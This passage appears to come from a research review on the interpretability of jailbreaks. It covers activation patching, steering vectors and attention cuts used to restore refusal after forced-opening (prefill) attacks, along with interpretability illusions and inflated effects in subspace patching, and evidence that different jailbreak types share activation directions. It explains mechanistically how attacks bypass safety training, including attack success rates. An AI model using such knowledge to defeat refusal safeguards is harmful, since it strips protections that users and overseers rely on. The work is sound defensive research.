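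An earlier version of this control was flawed because it varied two things at once. Kwon changed the forced words when changing "all" positions, but not when changing either half. In a later test with 60 requests, changing the first half restored 57% of refusals with the forced words included and none without them. Changing only the forced words and the first generated token restored 10%, so the forced words were necessary but not sufficient.

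The poor result for the second half is harder to interpret because by then the model has written several words of a compliant answer. The test also stopped after 18 generated tokens, so it would have missed a refusal that began later.

The effect also depends on the wording of the attack. The same intervention restored 86% of refusals after a very short opening, but at most 12% after a longer one that promised detailed help. The 48% at layer 12 therefore applies to one combination of model and opening.

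A separate test compared adding the vector to the answer only with adding it everywhere, including the prompt.

| Where the vector was added | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48% | 12% |
| Prompt and answer | 58% | 40% |

Adding the vector everywhere restored a few more refusals but also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Kwon suggests that adding a vector over the prompt makes the request itself look harmful to the model. This could also help explain why adding the refusal direction at every token made Arditi and colleagues' models refuse harmless questions.

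Restricting the vector to the answer only partly solved the problem. At 1.5 times the strength, refusals rose to 74% for harmful requests, but also to 28% for harmless ones. At twice the strength, the model no longer produced usable text.

### New prompts and the model's own refusing state

A vector may work only on the prompts used to construct it. To check this, Kwon recomputed the harm direction from 200 requests and tested it on 100 others. It restored 42% of refusals, compared with 13% for random vectors, so most of the effect carried over to new requests.

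A different vector worked much better. Using 260 requests, Kwon averaged the activations over the early part of the answer in clean runs, where the model refused, and subtracted the corresponding average for attacked runs, where it complied. Adding this vector during the first half of the answer restored 74% of refusals on 100 new requests, while a random vector of the same length restored none. On Phi-3-mini, a model from another family, the figures were 69% and 2%.

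This vector was also fairly selective. It raised refusals of harmful requests to 75% in a repeat of the test, but refusals of harmless ones only from 12% to 18%. It therefore did more than push the model towards typical refusal phrases, since that should have affected both kinds of request.

Kwon's experiment adds one averaged vector, which is a single direction, although Kwon describes the intervention as restoring the model's full multidimensional state and contrasts it with using a single direction. The result therefore counts against the paper's conclusion that no single direction can restore refusal cleanly. The harm direction seems to have been a worse choice than the averaged vector.

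The new requests also came from AdvBench, so this control does not show that the vectors work on requests written in another style. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because a probe trained on AdvBench gave AdvBench's harmful requests an average score of 0.97 but unsafe requests from another collection only 0.49.

### Cutting attention to the forced opening

The experiments so far show that changing the early answer can restore refusal, but not how the forced words keep the model complying. They might act only once, when the model writes its first word, or the model might keep attending to them. Kwon tested the second possibility by preventing early answer tokens from attending to the forced words in every layer and head.

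The forced words received about 8% of the attention on average. Cutting attention to them removed this share, and the remaining weights grew so that each head's weights still added up to 1. Any cut of this size might disrupt the answer, so for the control, Kwon cut attention to the same number of other prompt tokens, chosen to receive nearly the same total attention. Choosing tokens at random would have been an unfair comparison, because a few template tokens receive far more attention than the rest.

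| Intervention | Refusal | Harmful instructions in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| Cut to the forced words, early answer | 24% | 18% |
| Cut to the forced words, late answer | 4% | 53% |
| Cut to the forced words, whole answer | 29% | 3% |
| Matched cut to other tokens, early answer | 1% | 50% |

The early cut raised refusals by 21 percentage points, and the matched cut did not raise them. On harmless requests, the early cut raised refusals only from 0% to 4%. Attention to the forced words therefore helps keep the attack going. The experiment cannot show how the attack starts, because the model computes the first generated token directly from the last forced word, before the cut takes effect.

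Cutting attention to the forced words stops the harmful continuation more reliably than it restores refusal. Cutting it throughout the answer nearly eliminated harmful instructions, but the model refused only 29% of the time. About two-thirds of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful instructions.

### The same cut in an untuned model

This result could mean that the forced words suppress a safety mechanism and that cutting attention to them lets it work again. It could also mean that the model is continuing the text it has been given, as any language model would. In that case, once it can no longer attend to the opening, it is less likely to continue the harmful answer and sometimes refuses.

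Both explanations predict more refusals in a chat model, so Kwon repeated the cut in base models, which have had no safety training. If the forced words worked mainly by suppressing a mechanism created by that training, the cut should have had little effect on them. The table shows how often the answers contained harmful instructions.

| Model | No cut | Cut to the forced words | Matched cut |
|---|---|---|---|
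| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the cut removed 65% of the harmful answers from the chat version and 61% from the base version. This is good evidence that most of the effect comes from ordinary text continuation. On this reading, the attack starts the answer at a point where safety training has little influence, so it doesn't need to switch off a safety mechanism.

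Safety training still made some difference. The cut lowered the probability of the compliant continuation, and Kwon measured how much of that lost probability went to refusal words. The share was 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model. This measurement cannot show whether a suppressed mechanism became active again or the chat model has just learned to refuse when nothing else determines its answer.

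A related experiment on MLPs shows that an averaged vector can restore refusal without revealing how the attack works. Kwon computed the difference between early MLP outputs in clean and attacked runs, and adding it restored refusal in 47% of cases. But when a path patch sent the effect of the attention cut through the early MLPs alone, the probability of refusal words barely changed. The vector contained information that could produce a refusal, but the attack did not seem to work by changing that information in the MLPs. The same caution applies to the vector that restored 74% of refusals, because Kwon built it similarly.

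The base-model control assumes that an untuned model has no refusal mechanism, which is not quite true. The 2024 forum post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that three base models refused an average of 48% of harmful requests. Deleting the refusal direction removed nearly all the refusals in two of them. Commenters pointed out that developers sometimes include instruction data in pretraining, as Qwen2's developers did. But even Pythia-12B, whose training data is public, refused 13% of requests.

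Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeEvo* that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which Kwon also used, refused 35% of harmful queries. Deleting about 0.8% of its MLP neurons eliminated these refusals. The base models in the control may therefore contain a weak refusal mechanism. That mechanism probably does not explain the results, because very little of the probability that the cut freed in the base model went to refusal words.

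Deng and colleagues explain a similar attack as a competition between the safety heads and continuation heads described earlier. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, multiplying the output of three safety heads by five lowered the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. Their random-head control shows that the choice of heads matters. But they did not test their explanation in a base model, where the continuation heads might play the same role, which would make them part of ordinary text generation.

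### Safety training and the first words of an answer

Ordinary continuation can defeat refusal because safety training often has little effect beyond the start of an answer, as Qi and colleagues argued in 2024. The probability of a particular harmful answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}) = P(\text{first token} \mid \text{request}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{request, first token})$$

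Training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor, leaving the second close to 1. Once an attacker supplies the first token, only the second factor matters. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded 42% of the time with five supplied tokens and 57% with 40. Qi and colleagues then trained the model on examples in which a harmful opening is followed by a refusal, and the success rate fell to between 3% and 5%.

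Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, suggest why training has this pattern. After a refusal has begun, a base model already gives high probability to the words that continue it, so training has little to correct at later positions. They prove that the relevant gradients are small if the model is almost certain of each later token. In their measurements, however, the average probability was only about 0.5, where the bound is too loose to show that the gradients are small. The explanation is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it for real models.

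The experiments support the role of continuation. Inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal could make the model continue with harmful text, even after many tokens of refusal. Protecting only the start of an answer would not prevent this.

Vulnerability to forced openings is still common. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) obtained harmful answers from all 50 models they tested. Newer training methods have reduced the vulnerability but not eliminated it. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), training lowered the average success of forced openings across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to assess a request before answering, which moves the main effect of training from the first words of a refusal to the assessment.

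Training models to recover from harmful openings also has limits. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with this training. After a 500-token harmful opening, it refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set. The original model refused almost none, so the training helped, but the trained model still often continued the harmful text.

### How far the results reach

One independent researcher carried out Kwon's study, and the full set of patching experiments covers only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. The results differed in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, which still refused 24% of requests under attack. The early attention cut did not increase refusals in this model, but it reduced harmful instructions from 16% to zero, compared with 23% under the matched cut. The effect on continuation therefore seems more general than the return of refusal.

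Phrase matching is another weakness. When the harm direction was added at layer 12, many of the answers without a refusal phrase still avoided the request and gave no harmful information, so the refusal rate understated how many answers were safe. When Kwon removed the first attention layer from a model without the forced opening, refusal phrases disappeared completely, but Kwon read the answers and found gibberish, so the missing phrases were not evidence of a successful way to stop refusal.

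### A checklist of controls

The controls apply to other jailbreaks too, although a prompt-based attack also changes activations over the prompt.

| Control | Claim it protects | Result that would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Use a donor from harmless requests | Restoration depends on information about harm | The harmless donor restores refusal equally often |
| Add many random vectors of the same length | The chosen direction matters | Many random vectors do as well |
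| Change other positions by the same total amount | The chosen positions matter | Other positions work equally well |
| Vary the strength | The effect does not depend on an extreme change | Refusal returns only when the text starts to break down |
| Compare injection sites and include harmless requests | The intervention restores refusal selectively | The model also refuses many harmless requests |
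| Test on new prompts, preferably from another source | The effect is not specific to the original prompts | The effect disappears on the new prompts |
| Cut equal attention to other tokens | Attention to the chosen tokens matters | The matched cut has the same effect |
| Repeat the intervention in a base model | The mechanism comes from safety training | The base model shows the same effect |
| Read the answers and score their content | The model really refuses or complies | The answers are evasive or unreadable |

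## When a chosen subspace changes more than the model itself would

A subspace patch can pass most of these controls and still restore refusal through a mechanism the model does not normally use. The patch combines part of one state with the rest of another, and the combination can have effects that neither state has alone. This is most likely when a researcher searches for the subspace with the largest effect.

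### A patch that bypasses the coordinate the network uses

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small network. The network takes a number x, computes the state (x, 0, x) and combines the three coordinates with readout weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x.

The first coordinate varies with the input but has a weight of zero, so it is disconnected from the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

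Suppose the recipient run has x = 1 and the donor run has x = 5, so their states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher patches along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2.

- The coordinate along v is 1/√2 in the recipient and 5/√2 in the donor.
- The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times v, which comes to (2, 2, 0).
- The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The output now matches the donor's exactly, although the third coordinate still has the recipient's value. This happens because the first coordinate differs between the runs and the second affects the output. Patching along either alone would not have changed the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the result wrongly suggests that the network uses v to pass on the input.

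They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must name the person receiving a gift. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John give someone a bottle of milk, the model should answer Mary. Using distributed alignment search, they trained one direction to carry the order of the two names, first inside the MLP of layer 8 and then in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A drop of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

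| What the patch copies | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and copying the whole state slightly strengthened the right answer. The MLP's internal state has 3,072 dimensions but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 internal dimensions are disconnected and have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

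The residual stream direction held up much better. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is safer in general, because everything the model has computed at a position passes through it and no earlier component can bypass the patch. This is reassuring for refusal, since researchers usually take refusal directions from the residual stream. But the removal test is less clear-cut in the residual stream, because no direction there is disconnected from every later component. Makelov and colleagues had to define "disconnected" relative to three attention heads that earlier work had found important for the task.

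### The reply and the remaining dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that a good direction can fail the removal test. They apply the test to (0, 0, 1), the direction the toy network really uses. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

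The 20% figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The formula for subspace patching requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the patch then has its full effect. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss. The illusory direction also passes the test, because its relevant part rescales to the same vector. The test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones here because the toy network has a single output and therefore only one relevant direction. The test is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, which has up to 768 relevant dimensions.

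Their stronger, more general objection is that a network's states usually vary along some directions that later computation ignores, so even a faithful direction will tend to have a disconnected part. Calling the result an illusion also assumes that some coordinates are more real than others. Rotating the toy network's coordinates can make the illusory direction take the role of the third coordinate. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but point out that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as the MLP and the residual stream.

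Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a null result. The logit difference can change by a large percentage without changing the answer. For example, it halves if the probability of the right answer falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone. In their other experiments, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only have learned to produce one particular answer.

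Neither side denies that a subspace patch can change the output where a whole-state patch does not, but they disagree about whether this reveals anything about the model. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure". Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

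Restoring refusal in a jailbroken run by patching along an illusory direction would show that the direction can control refusal. It would not show that the jailbreak worked by changing the model's activations along that direction, because the dormant part may be the same in the clean and attacked runs.

### How a part can exceed the whole

In the GPT-2 results, copying one direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state that contains it, even in the residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen.

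Let Δ be the donor's activation minus the recipient's, and let w be the gradient of the measure, such as a refusal logit difference. To first order, which means treating the measure as a linear function of the activation, the effects are

$$\text{whole state: } w \cdot \Delta \qquad\qquad \text{one direction } d \text{ of length 1: } (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

If a set of perpendicular directions spans the whole space, their separate effects add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One direction's effect can therefore exceed that total only when the effects of the other directions sum to a negative number.

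Suppose w = (1, 0) and Δ = (3, 4). The measure depends only on the first coordinate, but the runs differ in both.

| Direction patched | Change in the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (3, 4) | 3 |
| (1, 0), the gradient's direction | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the difference | (3, 4) | 3 |
| (2, 1)/√5, halfway between these two | (4, 2) | 4 |
| (−1, 2)/√5, the remainder | (−1, 2) | −1 |

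The best single direction always lies halfway between the gradient and the difference, and its effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot \Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 + 1 \times 5) = 4$$

Patching along the best direction moves the first coordinate by 4, although the donor and recipient differ by only 3 there. The extra movement comes from the second coordinate, which the measure ignores. Patching the remainder has a negative effect only because it moves the first coordinate back by 1. These effects do not show that the model contains a mechanism opposing refusal, or that the best direction isolates refusal more cleanly than the others.

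The larger the angle between the gradient and the difference, the more the effect of a single direction can exceed that of the whole state. In the example, the angle is 53° and the best direction has an effect a third larger than the whole state's. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last state before the output, in tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, by the same formula, a single direction can have up to 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

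An excess and the illusion can each occur without the other. In the toy network, patching the illusory direction changes the output by 4, as does patching the whole state, so comparing their effects would not reveal the illusion. In GPT-2, patching the residual stream direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state, but Makelov and colleagues had other good evidence that the model uses that direction. For example, it was very similar to the direction that most affects which name the relevant heads attend to (cosine similarity 0.78).

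### The training objective and the excess

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how much of the excess comes from the way researchers train a direction. They used 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks in areas such as grammar, sentiment and facts about cities. They began at the last state before the output, where whole-state patching reproduces the donor's output exactly.

Distributed alignment search usually trains a direction with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the donor's answer becomes more probable, even after the patch has matched the donor run. Directions trained this way had a median effect between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained from the same initial directions but penalised any deviation from the whole-state effect. The resulting effects differed from it by a median of only 3.0%. Only the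 objective had changed, so most of the excess must have come from it.

This also helps explain why distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching in published results on CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects.

Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped sites inside six models with up to a billion parameters. At 16,489 of 18,221 sites, patching along a direction trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. Training the direction to match the total effect of changing the input still left an excess at most sites, because a single site normally produces only part of that effect. Training it to match the whole-state effect at the same site removed most of the excess.

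Patching a trained direction changed the output at 4,300 sites where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect, but a few were large enough to mislead.

Much of the excess passed through attention. A trained direction can make later tokens attend more to the patched position, even where copying the whole state would not. Fixing the attention weights at their unpatched values removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect. For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the verb of a short film review at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Patching the trained direction produced 86% of the total effect, while patching the whole state produced about 10%. With attention fixed, the trained direction's effect fell to 9%.

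Testing on new prompts reveals when a direction works only on the training examples, but it does not rule out an inflated effect, which can carry over to new examples of the same kind. Comparing the direction with random ones is not sufficient either, because even an inflated effect should be much larger than theirs.

Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore propose a check for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction.

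1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Also measure how much the site adds when patched together with another part of the prompt at the same layer, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference. If it is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
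3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs per prompt pair and no further training.

For refusal, the check requires a continuous measure. If the whole state and the chosen direction both restore refusal on every prompt, a yes-or-no measure will show no difference between them, however far the direction pushes the logits. The additivity result holds only to first order, so it may be a poor approximation for jailbreaks that change activations greatly. The comparison itself uses measured effects, so it doesn't rely on that approximation.

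### States outside the model's normal range

Both the illusion and the excess can involve states that the model would never compute from a prompt. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, so it is outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that this can happen for almost any shape. It also reports states outside the normal range when researchers added mean-difference vectors, rebuilt activations from sparse autoencoder features, or patched a trained subspace.

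Such a state can be harmless if the unusual part has no effect on later computation, but it is a problem when it activates something normally inactive. In the paper's example, a small network sorts four-number states into classes A and B. One of its units adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive.

- The normal states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The unit's total is 0 for both, so it is silent.
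- The normal states of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The totals are −1 and −2, so it is silent again.
- The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the total is 0.5.

The network now chooses class A only because this unit has become active. If A meant refusal and B meant compliance, adding the mean difference would cause a refusal through a unit that plays no part in normal refusals, yet it would appear to restore the normal refusal mechanism. A difference of means can therefore mislead in this way too, even though no one trained it to have a large effect.

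The paper tries to reduce the problem by penalising patched states that are far from comparable normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to normal without making the patch less successful. But a smaller distance does not guarantee that the patch avoids silent units, and the paper offers no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

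### Planting hidden pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches rely on a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026) added such pathways themselves in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, and "he" or "she" to match a person.

Each pathway consisted of 24 units that activated only when a later state went further in some direction than it had on any test prompt. The units were therefore inactive on normal prompts and did not change the model's answers. After a patch succeeded, Liu and Chen switched the units off. If the answer flipped back, the patch had depended on the planted pathway.

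The pathways came in four types. The first used new units that wrote directly to the output. The second drove one existing neuron beyond its normal range, and the third did the same with 64. The fourth spread its influence over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

The obvious way to detect successes that depend on a planted pathway is to measure the distance between the patched state and the nearest normal state. Liu and Chen compared this with a test on later layers. They reran the patched model while holding every later MLP neuron within its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. A variant first moves the combined activity of each layer closer to that of similar normal runs. The table shows how well each method identified the successes that depended on a planted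 pathway, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover all models and both tasks.

| Detector | Some neurons out of range | Every neuron in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest normal state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Hold each later neuron within its range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Move later activity towards normal runs first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from normal states was often worse than chance at flagging misleading successes, because they tended to be closer to those states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

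The later-layer test works well when individual neurons leave their normal range. This is partly by design, since holding the new units at zero is almost the same as switching the pathway off. The test is unreliable when only the combination of neurons is unusual. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector reliably found those cases. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention. This is a serious gap because Tanyel and Ayvaz found much of the excess in attention.

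Training made reliance on the planted pathways much more likely. On the pronoun task, when the pathways could push neurons out of range, distributed alignment search depended mostly on the pathways in 81% to 100% of its successes. In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, and the patch still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases. The penalty was less effective when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the model's main directions for the task. On the pronoun task, it cut successes under this restriction from 66% to 17% of cases for one type of pathway and by less for two others, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

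### How common the problem is in unmodified models

The benchmark shows what can happen when a model contains a hidden pathway, but it doesn't measure how often models contain one. To study that, Liu and Chen applied the later-layer test to the same four models without planted pathways, adding the gift task in three of them. In every model and task, at most 0.8% of successful whole-state patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary trained directions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons.

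A harder version of the search excluded the directions along which the states varied most, along with the direction that ordinary training had found. In Pythia-6.9B, with one direction of greatest variation excluded, the search still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes relied on out-of-range neurons. The model likely represents the answer in more than a few directions, which would explain why the search still succeeded.

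Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the one direction of greatest variation excluded, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task relied on out-of-range neurons. All of these cases occurred at the final token. The model normally uses these neurons, but here they were pushed beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers may react to the test itself and make the reliance look greater than it is.

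Despite the low rates elsewhere, ordinary models could still contain many misleading pathways that keep every neuron in range. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold identified at most 2.6% of the misleading successes of this kind, compared with 80% to 94% of those that involved out-of-range neurons.

### What carries over to a refusal subspace

None of these experiments tested refusal. They used grammar, pronouns, names, facts, sentiment and similar tasks, and nearly all the models were base models without safety training. Liu and Chen ran one small exploratory test on an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and found one such case among 599 successes, but the test did not use the chat format. The measured rates are therefore weak evidence about refusal in chat models. The arithmetic still applies to any patch along a direction, but how much it matters depends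 on how the researcher chose the subspace.

Patching along a difference of means carries the least risk. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, it has the same first-order effect as patching the whole state if all the pairs differ along a single direction and each pair's class determines its answer. In their measurements, the two effects were close at most sites. But a refusal direction normally comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests, while a jailbreak experiment patches between clean and attacked runs, which may differ along another direction.

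In the earlier two-dimensional example, the clean state was (5, 5), the attacked state was (3.6, −0.2), and patching along r = (0.6, 0.8) gave (6.6, 3.8). Copying the whole clean state would raise the first coordinate by 1.4, but patching along r raises it by 3.0. If refusal depends only on that coordinate, the patch along r has more than twice the effect of copying the whole state, even though r is a difference of means.

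Steering and deletion need separate tests because neither copies a value from a matching donor run. Large changes are a particular concern. Liu and Chen trained some directions before planting any pathways, then applied those directions at up to four times the normal strength. In the Pythia models, 39% to 63% of the resulting successes on the pronoun task relied on planted pathways that could push neurons out of range. A refusal direction that works only at high strength may likewise activate something that normal refusals do not use.

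Feature searches fall in between. LOCA, for example, ranks its patches by the same product of gradient and difference that produces the excess, though its objective does not reward going beyond the clean run's prediction. The search can choose only from the autoencoder's features, which limits how large the excess can get. But those features are not perpendicular, so their effects need not add up to the effect of the whole state. The sensible comparison is to copy the whole clean state at the same tokens.

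Subspaces trained to produce refusal deserve the most caution. An objective that keeps rewarding a higher probability of refusal can inflate the measured effect, as similar objectives did in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments. Liu and Chen's results also suggest that training will use a hidden pathway if that is easier than using the normal one. It would be safer to train the subspace to match the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. Training it to match the clean run's refusal is a weaker safeguard, because the site may normally account for only a small part of the difference between the runs.

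Whatever the method, a researcher can patch the whole state, the chosen subspace and the remainder separately. Suppose the recovery scores are 0.4, 0.9 and −0.5. Patching the subspace alone restores most of the refusal signal, but patching in the clean run's whole state restores less than half of it. The 0.9 is then evidence about what the subspace can do, and 0.4 is the better estimate of how much the site contributes to the difference between the two runs.

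The distinction also matters for model editing. Makelov and colleagues showed that changing an MLP's weights along a single direction can alter a fact by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not that MLP stores the fact. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise a similar concern about safety edits. An edit trained to remove a behaviour may work through a pathway the model does not normally use for that behaviour and leave the normal pathway intact. With a jailbreak, the edited model might refuse the prompts used in training while the mechanism the attack exploits remains unchanged.

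## Whether different attacks fail through the same subspace

A subspace that restores refusal after one jailbreak may do nothing against another. One repair could protect against many attacks if they all change the same few directions, but each attack may need its own repair if they change different things.

A direct test would choose a subspace using one kind of attack, copy the clean run's activations in that subspace into runs under other attacks, and count how often refusal returns. Most of the evidence is less direct and comes from steering, probes and measurements of how far activations extend along chosen directions.

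### Evidence for a shared mechanism

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) provides the best evidence that attacks have something in common. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and tested seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked on a model, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference between the model's activations on the same request with and without the jailbreak. They used 282 pairs of prompts and took the activations from a middle layer, at the last token of the user's text.

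They then subtracted one vector at a time, at every token, while the model processed attacks that had previously succeeded. Most of these attacks were of a different type from the one the vector was derived from. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length.

Ball and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites of them. In a further test, they removed this direction from each jailbreak vector before subtracting the vector. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded, averaged over all the vectors of each kind.

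| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 35.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

The jailbreak vectors stopped nearly all the attacks, even when the attacks looked very different from each other. A vector computed from optimised suffixes stopped every attack in the three models where Ball and colleagues tested it. The results for the Llama models are less certain because only two or three types of jailbreak worked on them, leaving 37 to 50 test cases per model.

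Removing the harmfulness direction made the vectors much less effective in every model except MPT 7B. The shortened vectors still stopped more attacks than the random ones did, so harmfulness was probably not the only thing the attacks had in common. It is also possible that a single direction does not capture everything the model represents about harm, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. (The paper gives Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B exactly the same average and standard deviation in this test, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.)

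In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made the activation at the end of the user's text less similar to the harmfulness direction, which supports the idea that harmfulness plays a role. But the types of jailbreak that lowered this similarity most were not the most successful. For example, one role-play jailbreak succeeded on about 96% of requests to Qwen1.5 14B even though it lowered the similarity comparatively little.

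Some of the transfer may come from general disruption of the model. Subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by as much as 16 percentage points. The vectors also transferred best in Qwen among the four models with the most test cases (Qwen, MPT and the two Vicuna models). Disruption is a less likely explanation for MPT and the Vicuna models, which lost at most 2.8 points.

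### What the transfer of a vector can show

A vector from one attack can undo another attack even if the two work in different ways. Suppose a model adds two signals, *a* and *b*, and refuses if the total exceeds 4. Attack A removes *a*, and attack B removes *b*.

| Run | *a* | *b* | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 3 | 3 | 6 | Refuses |
| Attack A | 0 | 3 | 3 | Complies |
| Attack B | 3 | 0 | 3 | Complies |
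| Attack B, minus the jailbreak vector for A | 6 | 0 | 6 | Refuses |
| Attack B, with *a* copied from the clean run | 3 | 0 | 3 | Complies |

The jailbreak vector for A is (−3, 0), so subtracting it raises *a* by 3. Under attack B, this doubles *a* and makes up for the missing *b*. The vector therefore transfers perfectly, which wrongly suggests that the attacks have an effect in common. Subspace patching avoids this mistake because it sets *a* to its value in the clean run. Attack B has not changed that value, so the patch does nothing.

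The jailbreak vectors in this example are at right angles, whereas those of Ball and colleagues were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. If each vector were the sum of a shared part and its own part, at right angles to all the others, the shared part would make up roughly half to two-thirds of the squared length. The attacks therefore seem to shift activations partly in the same direction.

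That shared shift may not be what makes the attacks succeed, and might partly reflect something most jailbreak prompts contain, such as extra instructions around the request. Ball and colleagues compared the vectors with one for an unsuccessful attack, which translated the request into Italian, and found much lower similarity. But a translation adds no instructions, so failed jailbreaks with as much added text as the successful ones would be a better control.

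Subtracting the vectors might also push the model towards refusing any request. In most of the models, the vectors pointed partly away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting them partly adds that direction. Ball and colleagues showed that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions. Subtracting the jailbreak vectors on harmless requests would show how much of the transfer comes from this general push towards refusal.

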